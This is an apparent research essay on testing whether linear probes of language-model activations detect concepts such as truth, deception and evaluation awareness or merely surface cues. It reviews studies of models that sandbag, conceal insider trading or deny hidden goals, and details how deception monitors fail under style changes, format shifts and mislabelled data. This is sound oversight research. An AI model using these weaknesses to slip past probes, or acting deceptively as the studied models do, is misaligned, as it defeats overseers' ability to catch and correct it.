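The rule "false if it contains *not*" fails on the 50 true sentences with "not" and the 200 false ones without it. Those two cells form a conflict set. A two-by-two design uses all four cells with equal numbers of sentences, so the rule is right exactly half the time. The steps are:

1. Write each item in all four versions, changing as little as possible: Paris is in France, is not in France, is in Australia, is not in Australia.
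2. Have someone check the labels afresh, because an edit can change more than the cue.
3. Keep all versions of an item in the same half of the data.
4. Confirm that a classifier given only the cue is at chance.
5. Report the share of sentences the probe calls true in each cell.

These shares give two effects:

label effect = average difference between true and false sentences with the same cue

cue effect = average difference between sentences with and without the cue, for the same label

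A good truth probe has a label effect near 100 points and a cue effect near 0. It should also perform at chance when scored against the cue's labels instead of the truth labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) runs this check on every pair of concepts it studies.

The same four cells can serve as training data, since a probe gains little from a cue that doesn't predict the label. If writing new sentences is impractical, the researcher can weight each existing sentence by 1 / (size of its cell). Each of the 50 true sentences with "not" then counts as much as nine of the 450 without it, so a few odd sentences can distort the probe.

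Editing also guards against wrongly blaming a cue. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent's behaviour is safe. For one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, a marker in the original data was associated with a gap of 10.48 points. Changing only the marker had an average effect of 0.00 points, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The researchers also made a placebo edit to measure how much the decisions changed after an edit that shouldn't matter.

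### The two-axis example with an uninformative cue

In the two-axis example, the early probe (1, 0) used only the cue and scored 0.92 at both layers. The late probe (2, 3) used both the cue and the meaning. Suppose that half the texts in each class have the cue. The classes no longer differ on average in the cue coordinate, but the cue still shifts each text's coordinate by +1 or −1, which raises that coordinate's variance from 1 to 2. At the late layer, the late probe's separation is 3 × 3 = 9 and its spread is √(2² × 2 + 3² × 1) = 4.1, so its AUROC is about Φ(9 / (√2 × 4.1)) = 0.94.

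| Probe and test layer | Cue follows label | Cue independent | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probe, early layer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Early probe, late layer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Late probe, early layer | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Late probe, late layer | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Late probe retrained on balanced data, late layer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The early probe relies on the cue, even though it transfers perfectly between layers. Testing it on balanced data at either layer exposes this reliance. The late probe also falls to 0.50 at the early layer, but only because that layer contains no information about truth. Retraining on balanced data gives the probe (0, 1), which does not use the cue. It scores slightly lower than the original probe when the cue points to the right answer and much higher when the cue points to the wrong one.

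### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

The most thorough use of this design concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for real. Researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared such probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as lettered answer choices, which the probes could be detecting instead.

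Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose with four cells:

- **Benchmark format, evaluation:** questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Casual format, deployment:** the first messages of real conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT.
- **Casual format, evaluation:** the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.
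- **Benchmark format, deployment:** ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova matched the two by length, leaving 1,076 in each cell, but did not match the other two cells. The rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual turns were shorter. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only messages that suited a benchmark template.

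The standard probe was trained on the two usual cells, benchmark evaluation and casual deployment. The paired probe was trained on all four cells, with 20% of the prompts held out for testing. Both used the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark, deployment |
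|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

From these figures, format has an effect of about 97 points on the standard probe, and purpose has an effect of about 2. Changing only the tone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual messages to sound academic but kept their layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as deployment.

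The first rewrites partly hid the effect of format because DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer. The probe classified only 55–70% of those multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

The error rate hardly changes with depth. The standard probe classified 94.3% of the reformatted messages as evaluations at layers 8 and 16, 94.5% at layer 24, and 94.6% at layers 30 and 31. Each probe was trained and tested at the same layer, so these figures don't measure transfer between layers. But if later layers had made format harder to read and purpose easier, the late probes should have made fewer errors than the early ones, and they made about as many.

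### Whether the paired probe reads the source

The paired probe cut the error to between 4.8% and 7.2% at the five layers reported, with 7.2% at layer 24. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the context, but it could instead have learned where the texts came from. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, and every evaluation prompt comes from one of four benchmarks. The random split puts texts from all of these sources in both training and test data, so a probe that recognises the sources would also have a low error.

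Two results point that way. The paired probe classified all of the MuTual prompts as evaluations, although each is the opening turn of a dialogue and gives a model little reason to think it is taking a test. It also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. Those are test prompts too, but from sources it hadn't seen. This isn't decisive, because a probe could reasonably miss them if the harmful requests look like ones from real users. Devbunova argues that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors.

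Holding out whole sources would be a better test. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this for probes that detect malicious prompts, testing on each of 29 datasets in turn after training on the other 28. It concluded that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and features specific to each dataset. AUROC could be computed only for the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts. Devbunova's design has only one source of casual evaluation prompts and one of deployment prompts, so neither can be held out.

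### Later studies of evaluation awareness

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused the four-cell data to ask 32 models directly whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the four-cell data.

They also applied probes trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts to the four cells, which comes closer to holding out the sources. In ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, but picking the highest of 25 or more scores inflates these figures by favouring layers that did well by chance. The average over all layers and models was about 0.51, so these probes provide little evidence of a general direction for evaluation.

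Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal representation that doesn't depend on format. Their probe, trained on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they reworded the prompts. But some of the rewrites add the same instructions to every prompt, which leaves the original differences between the classes in place. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that these differences are large enough for word counts alone to separate the same question set with an AUROC of 0.993.

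Noël also varied the wording used to build the probes. He wrote six wordings that presented a prompt as an evaluation and six that presented it as real use, and put identical task text inside each. Probes built from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for probes built from the same wording with different tasks. The probe's score could appear to rise or fall with model size, depending on the wording. He then randomly swapped which side of each training contrast counted as evaluation, which removes the meaning from the direction. The resulting scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones.

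Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to avoid the format problem by building their probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, style and length. At the best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they studied. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a probe built this way, which is reasonable as a claim about training. But they acknowledge that their test sets still differed in topic, style and length, and a direction that overlaps even slightly with format would score higher because of those differences.

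The models' reliance on format may depend on their size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons six models gave for calling a prompt an evaluation. Layout and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the reasons in models below 5 billion parameters, and about 60% in those near 12 billion. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, and six models are a small sample for inferring a trend.

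Some training sets now match positive and negative examples on surface features. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained probes on sentences in which a model says it suspects it is being tested, and on sentences of matching length and format without such a remark. The positive sentences presumably still share vocabulary about tests, so these probes also need to be tested on data where that vocabulary and the meaning disagree.

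### Which of two features a probe follows

When two features predict the label equally well, a probe tends to follow the one that changes the activations more. Suppose the training texts differ in features A and B together, which shift the average activation by δ(A) and δ(B). With equal noise in every direction, the best probe is δ(A) + δ(B). Its score for a text with A but not B, measured from the midpoint, is

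½ (δ(A) + δ(B)) · (δ(A) − δ(B)) = ½ (|δ(A)|² − |δ(B)|²)

so the larger shift wins, as it did when early truth probes ranked negated statements backwards. A single number per feature, its "feature strength", should therefore predict every contest.

Experiments with 37 features of text support this. Researchers trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B using text in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish code versus English prose, and then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. They fitted a strength for each feature so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the probe follows. For pairs left out of the fitting, the strengths predicted this correctly 96.5% of the time. A feature's strength also closely tracked how far that feature moved the average activation.

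Language was among the strongest features, and lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on data with a consistent cue will therefore probably learn the cue. Neither making the lies more blatant nor naming the intended feature in a prompt changed the probe much. Some features changed rank with depth, and language weakened markedly in the middle layers, but lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom throughout, so choosing a later layer is unlikely to help a probe learn them. These probes averaged over all tokens, which probably favours features present in every word.

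### Planting a shortcut and comparing directions

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted cues in the data used to fine-tune two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One sentiment cue put negative reviews in capitals and positive reviews in lower case. Another began negative reviews with "Speaker 2:" and positive reviews with "Speaker 1:". A third cue, word overlap between two sentences, occurs naturally in data labelled for whether one sentence implies the other.

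When 99% of the training reviews followed the capitalisation rule, Llama's accuracy on unmarked reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. During training, Singh fitted one probe for the label and another for the cue at every layer, and measured the absolute cosine between them. By the end of training, the cosine for capitals in the deep layers was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix it was below 0.01, although the prefix was still easy to detect. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the label's, and that being detectable isn't enough.

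His own results only partly support this. In Llama, the speaker prefix produced a gap of about 30 points between reviews that followed the rule and unmarked ones, twice the gap for word overlap, even though the prefix had almost no alignment with the label. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that a cue is harmless. The sentiment probes also came from only 100 examples, too few to estimate a direction precisely in a space of a thousand or more dimensions.

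Singh then added a penalty for alignment during fine-tuning. Accuracy on data without the shortcut rose for capitals and word overlap in both models, but not for the speaker prefix. All four gains were exactly 10.0 points, which is odd for separate experiments, and he used only one random seed, so the size of the gains needs confirmation. He didn't apply a probe from one layer to another, so the test of cross-layer transfer is still missing.

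### Removing a cue from the activations

Another option is to delete the cue from the activations before training the probe. If v is a cue direction of length 1, projection gives

h′ = h − (h · v) v

A single projection may leave the cue readable along other directions. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new cue probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no new probe beats chance. A newer method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does it in one step. For a cue with a single value per text, it computes

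h′ = h − σ × [σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and σ lists the covariance of each coordinate with the cue. After this step, every coordinate has zero covariance with the cue on the fitting data, so no linear probe can predict the cue on that data better than a constant guess.

Removing the cue direction can also remove the truth if the cue and the label go together in the fitting data. At the late layer of the two-axis example, the classes differ by (2, 3). If the cue always matches the label, a cue probe has the same training labels as a truth probe, so it also points along (2, 3). Deleting that direction leaves only (3, −2), along which the classes differ by 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the truth is deleted too. With balanced data, the cue probe points along (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves the truth intact.

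In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved the stronger result that a standard classifier for the cue can put some weight on label features even if the cue's own features predict it perfectly, because doing so widens the margin between its classes. In their experiments, iterative projection destroyed more label information as the correlation between cue and label increased, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

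In practice, erasing one property can also make correlated properties harder to predict. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how extended galaxies look. A new probe's R² for that measure fell from 0.903 to about zero, whereas erasing a shuffled version of the measure left it at 0.902. Erasing the real measure also lowered the R² for redshift, which indicates distance, by 0.105.

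Erasure has worked well where the cue was independent of the content. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about language from the vectors of Swiss court summaries available in pairs of languages. Searches for the matching summary improved in every comparison except one, where the results were already perfect. With balanced data of this kind, a researcher can fit the eraser and then reuse a larger, unbalanced dataset.

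The erasure still needs checking. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to new data, and trains fresh linear and nonlinear probes on held-out texts. Nonlinear erasure needs checking with more than one kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried three additional kinds after erasing gender from short biographies. Their accuracy in predicting gender was within 0.6 to 3.1 points of that from always guessing the more common gender, but they still identified the person's profession about 74% of the time.

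### Why deleting one direction doesn't test necessity

Researchers also delete a probe's direction inside a running model to test whether the model needs the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that the information usually survives the deletion, so a collapse in performance doesn't show that the model needs it, and unchanged performance doesn't show that the model can do without it.

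In his example, an activation stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from what remains. The model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate and succeeds if they use the second, but the label is still present in both cases.

Jiang tested this on small models trained to track properties such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones so far. After he deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On a bracket-nesting task, the deletion reduced one model's performance by about a third but did not reduce the new probe's accuracy.

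He then used iterative projection to delete up to 100 of 128 dimensions. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, whereas deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The models depended on what the probes had found, although deleting one direction had suggested that they did not.

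Even with this procedure, a new probe still beat chance in many runs when Jiang reached his cap on the number of directions. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 erasures brought a new probe down to chance. In one small model, 23 deletions did so, but the model performed as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear encoding, which linear erasure can't rule out.

Deleting the direction found by Gemma's preference probe hardly changed the model's choices, but those choices may still depend on the information, which other directions could supply. A cue such as "not" could also remain in other directions after one is deleted. Before concluding that a truth probe still works without this cue, a researcher should train a new probe for "not" on the edited activations and confirm that it fails.

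### Why a causal effect doesn't show meaning

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even if the direction represents a surface cue. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction at three layers. The model's AUROC for telling evaluations from real use fell by up to 0.123, compared with 0.009 for a random direction. The same model's judgements of the four-cell prompts had depended largely on format. If its judgements depend partly on whether a prompt is laid out like a benchmark, steering it along a layout direction should change them too. The random control shows only that the evaluation direction affects these judgements more than an arbitrary direction does.

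The usual steering direction makes this more likely because it is the difference between the class averages, which includes everything that distinguishes the classes in the training data. In the two-axis example it is (2, 3), so steering along it changes the cue as well as the meaning. The direction that best predicts the label can differ from it because a probe also adjusts for noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* treats the two directions separately for this reason. A steering result therefore may not apply to the probe.

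*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering direction a "control handle". It requires further evidence for the claim that the model represents the concept, such as the direction working on other kinds of data and leaving unrelated behaviour unchanged. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could build the direction from balanced prompts and steer the model on all four combinations of format and meaning. The effect should be similar in benchmark and casual formats, and the model's ability to tell the formats apart shouldn't change.

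## A worked example: checking a deception probe

Suppose someone claims that a linear probe detects deception in a language model. Text baselines come first because they need no activations and show which cues the later controls have to preserve. Transfer tests and control probes come next because they mostly reuse saved activations. Conflict sets come last because they usually require new data.

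### The original probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. Each training example starts with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers then insert a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's response. The same statement appears under both instructions, and the probe has to tell from the response tokens' activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the activations stop before the statement turns out true or false.

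Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a range of layers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and chose layer 22 of 80. They tested the probe on models that conceal insider trading or sandbag (underperform on purpose), and its AUROC was above 0.96. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, but a monitor using the probe at the corrected threshold would miss more than a quarter of deceptive responses.

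The probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. An online replication on Qwen 3.5-4B, *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, shows why the choice of negative examples matters. Its probe separated honest from deceptive role-play with an AUROC of 0.976, but scored only 0.642 against ordinary chat. It may therefore have been detecting the style of role-play.

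### Text baselines

On the training data, a baseline that sees only the response performs at chance, as does a probe on the response tokens at layer 0, because the same words follow both instructions. A baseline that also sees the instruction is right every time. The probe at layer 22 must therefore be detecting something that reached the response tokens from the instruction. It could be an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues argue, or only a trace of the word "deceptive".

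The sandbagging data is a better test in this respect, because the prompt tells the model both to underperform on some kinds of question and to answer others normally. But this means the kind of question predicts the label. In a small study posted on a forum, a score based only on which question set an item came from reached an AUROC of 0.946 on 912 of Apollo's released responses, so even a perfect probe would score only slightly higher. The probe can't have learned this contrast from its training facts, which didn't include it, but the subject of a question might still shift activations along the probe's direction. A test set with each kind of question equally common under both labels would check for this.

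Authorship is another cue to rule out. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that used text embeddings (vectors from a sentence encoder) rather than internal activations. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It could also distinguish between honest texts by different models, so it had learned which model wrote the text. The result doesn't apply directly to activation probes, but the same problem can arise whenever one model writes the honest examples and another writes the lies. Lin and colleagues recommend using same-model pairs, controlling for whether answers are correct, and including a comparison in which both sides are honest.

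### Transfer to other datasets

Natarajan and colleagues trained the original kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark designed to pressure models into lying. Probes trained on the evaluation datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore predict the labels very well, though each of those probes may rely on cues specific to its own dataset.

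Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a small subset that would transfer. Probes restricted to about 14 of these directions, but still trained only on role-play, scored 0.929 and 0.832. These figures are upper bounds because the search used labels from the test datasets, but they show that the role-play data was sufficient to train a much better probe. When a language model described the directions that the original probe weighted most, it often mentioned surface features such as an explicit "yes" or "no".

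Two small forum studies give exploratory evidence that the ranking can reverse. In the first, role-play probes for five models scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored lowest, although Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 for the same model. The forum study used an earlier layer, about 27% of the way through the model, and its sample and scaling may also have differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

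The second study varied the probe's pooling method in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the same sandbagging responses, a probe that averaged over the whole response scored 0.221, while one that averaged over the last four tokens scored 0.577. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence containing the same answer raised the first score to 0.428 and lowered the second to 0.385. The replacement also removed the response's reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of format. In both studies, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text, so the probes weren't tested on the smaller models' own deception.

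Perfect transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on geography, science or history scored 1.000 on each of the other two topics. All the examples shared a template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned that template. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the AUROC from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer. A probe that reads the template could score this high even in the earliest layers, which would be surprising if it were reading a concept that takes many layers to compute.

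### Layer choice and layer mismatch

A probe may fail on a new dataset because its layer suits the old one better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained separate probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper layer, AUROC was higher on a game in which the model lies about itself (0.84, up from 0.76) and on denials of knowing the user's gender (0.56, up from 0.40), but lower on multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts (0.31, down from 0.64). Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose the surface features that probes rely on. That loss alone would move AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it, so the deeper probe seems to follow some feature that is negatively correlated with the label on these questions.

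*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested the layer explanation directly in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Its probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but transferred badly between kinds of deception. An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes three comparisons:

1. Train a probe on one kind of deception at the best layer for that kind, and test it on another kind at the same layer.
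2. Apply the same weights to activations from the layer that is best for the second kind.
3. Train a new probe on the first kind at that second layer, and test it there on the second kind.

If the layer were the problem, the third score should be well above the first. According to the summary, changing the layer made a net difference of −0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and −0.028 in the 27-billion one, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. The paper concludes that the failure is geometric, meaning the directions for different kinds of deception aren't aligned.

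Without this check, a low score on a new dataset could be explained by saying that the probe detects deception in general but comes from the wrong layer. The second comparison, a case of cross-layer transfer, can't rule this out alone, because representational drift might also make the probe fail. Retraining in the third comparison removes drift as an explanation. The remaining possible explanations are that the model represents different kinds of deception along different directions, or that the probe learned a cue peculiar to its training set.

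It is also unclear what the "best layer" means. According to Papernotes, the best layer was 8 of 26 in the smallest model and 33 of 34 in the next, with almost the same score. When several layers are close to perfect, tiny differences decide which one scores highest.

A full transfer matrix, which scores a probe from each layer on the activations of every other layer, would add more evidence. None of the experiments described here includes one for a deception probe, so we don't know whether a deception probe from layer 22 would still work at layer 60, or whether a probe for the word "deceptive" would work just as well there.

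### A control for the instruction pair

Giving each fact a random label would help little here, because the held-out facts don't appear in training. A better control keeps the facts but replaces the honesty contrast in the instructions with an irrelevant one, such as a person who loves the sea versus one who loves mountains. The control probe will probably tell those two instructions apart easily. If it does, the deception probe's high accuracy on its own training contrast isn't evidence that it detects anything specific to deception. The useful comparison is between the two probes' accuracy on the sandbagging and insider-trading data, where the control probe should be at chance.

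Natarajan and colleagues ran a similar test. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception and seven control prompts for behaviour such as joking, role-playing and not knowing an answer. The control probes' scores formed a separate cluster, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary pair of instructions would yield the deception direction.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers and 2.5% for the training facts. They conclude that the probes capture intent, because the instruction changes the intent. But a probe that detected the instruction's wording would be just as sensitive to the choice of instruction. Noël found that probes for evaluation awareness pointed in quite different directions when he reworded the prompts. Testing several paraphrases of the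 instruction for each type of deception would show whether the type matters more than the phrasing.

*Pressure-Testing* examined another possible proxy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The correlation between uncertainty and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the score that uncertainty explained lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty doesn't explain why these probes work.

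### Changes of style and conflicting labels

*Pressure-Testing* changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, and its probes' mean AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485, about chance, according to Papernotes. Adding four styles to the training data brought AUROC on the unseen styles back to 0.979–0.983. Style didn't predict the label in the original training data, so it couldn't have been a shortcut there. More likely, the probes used directions that also vary with style because nothing in that data penalized doing so. The recovery shows that the activations do predict the label across styles.

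However, that label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. Papernotes reports that 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Consider a perfect detector of false answers on such data. It would rank 59% to 71% of the "deceptive" responses above all the honest ones and could only guess about the rest, which gives an AUROC of

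0.59 + 0.41 / 2 = 0.80 to 0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.86

A probe that scores 0.998 is too accurate to be detecting false answers. If the summary's figures are right, it must be detecting the instruction, even when the model ignores it. The style-augmented probes learned from the same kind of labels, so they probably detect the instruction too.

Ying and colleagues built a conflict set that separates truth from what the user expects. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be dishonest and then gave it true and false statements as responses. Under that instruction, a true statement violates the user's expectation, and they label it a lie. Against those labels, a probe for literal falsehood should score near 0 and a probe for violated expectations near 1. Their own probes and earlier ones all scored about 0.55, so none consistently tracked either falsehood or violated expectations.

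The label is open to dispute, because a user who asks for falsehoods and is told the truth hasn't obviously been deceived. But the probes did about as badly on a second dataset, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. That is more naturally called a lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the earlier failures don't mean the information was missing.

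One example from Natarajan and colleagues shows a similar confusion. A prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The original kind of probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified it correctly.

Another test removes the instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief, such as one about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning mentions the belief, which is evidence that the denials are lies. On prompted lies, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, two earlier detectors, one of them the Apollo probe, fell to 0.52 and 0.50. We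 would expect this drop from a probe that detects instructions to lie, although fine-tuning may also have moved the direction it uses.

### Broader training data

The most recent results are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to narrow data and small probes. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of honest and false examples and controls for length and number of messages. Where a family contained a model's own responses, they added responses from other sources so that authorship would not reveal the label.

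They also tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents carry out a hidden side task while doing a legitimate one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The hidden task is again in the agent's instructions, but steps before the agent starts on it count as negatives. A probe that detected only the instruction would wrongly flag those steps.

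Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed a test in which no text baseline could succeed. Two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe's score for each denial is the difference between its outputs when the model answers "Yes" and "No" to a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" Taking the difference cancels anything that shifts both outputs equally. However, the label still coincides with which model produced the activations, a confound similar to the authorship problem that Lin and colleagues found.

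A second test avoids this by comparing one model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of eight models and as low as 63% for another. Both classes now come from the same model but differ in the topic of the question, so each test controls for a difference that the other doesn't.

These results support a broader claim than the original probe does, with two reservations. First, the recommended probes combine many tokens and layers, and one is a small transformer. In the largest model tested, Kimi K3, they scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, while an average of linear probes scored 0.89. Second, in the hidden-goal tests, the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%. A text classifier is therefore too weak a baseline for those tests, and the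 probe should also have to beat what can be learned by asking the model.

### From results to claims

In the table, a probe "beats" the baseline if it clearly outperforms the best classifier given only the suspected cues. Selectivity is "positive" if it is above zero against a control that preserves those cues. The probe "holds" on the conflict set if it still predicts the correct label when the cue predicts the opposite one. "Transfer" means transfer between layers.

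| Baseline | Selectivity | Conflict set | Transfer | Strongest justified claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Zero | Fails | Either | The cue is enough to explain the probe's accuracy | Balance the cue in the training data and retrain |
| Beats, or selectivity is positive, or both | | Fails | Either | The activations may add information to the cue, but this probe doesn't follow the label without the cue | Check for accidental changes with a placebo edit, then retrain on balanced data |
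| Ties | Zero | Holds | Either | The probe can follow the label against this cue, though the original data couldn't show it | Repeat on a larger conflict set from new sources |
| Only one of the two is favourable | | Holds | Either | The cue doesn't explain the conflict result, but the evidence from the original data is mixed | Repeat with more shuffles and narrower cue groups |
| Beats | Positive | Holds | Fails | At this layer, the probe predicts the label without depending on the tested cues | Fit a map between layers without labels |
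| Beats | Positive | Holds | Succeeds | The same, along a direction that several layers share | Hold out whole sources, then intervene on the model |

Transfer changes what we can claim only in the last two rows, because a probe for a cue can transfer as well as a probe for a concept. The original deception probe belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on whether the baseline's input includes the instruction. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that this probe detects instructions to deceive in text similar to its training data.

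### What a report should state

Several of the disagreements above are hard to resolve because the studies differ in details that change the score. A report on a probe should state:

- **Layer:** its number, the total number of layers, and whether layer 0 means the embeddings.
- **Layer selection:** which layers the researchers tried, on what data, and whether that data also produced the final score.
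- **Token position:** which tokens the probe used in training and in testing, and how it pooled them.
- **Normalisation:** whether the means and scales came from the training data or the test data, and from which layer.
- **Text and labels:** the exact prompts, which model wrote each class of response, and how often the labels are wrong.
- **Baselines:** what each one could see, especially whether it saw the system prompt.
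- **Scores:** AUROC with its uncertainty, without flipping values below 0.5, and the false-positive rate on ordinary chat and fiction at a threshold fixed in advance.
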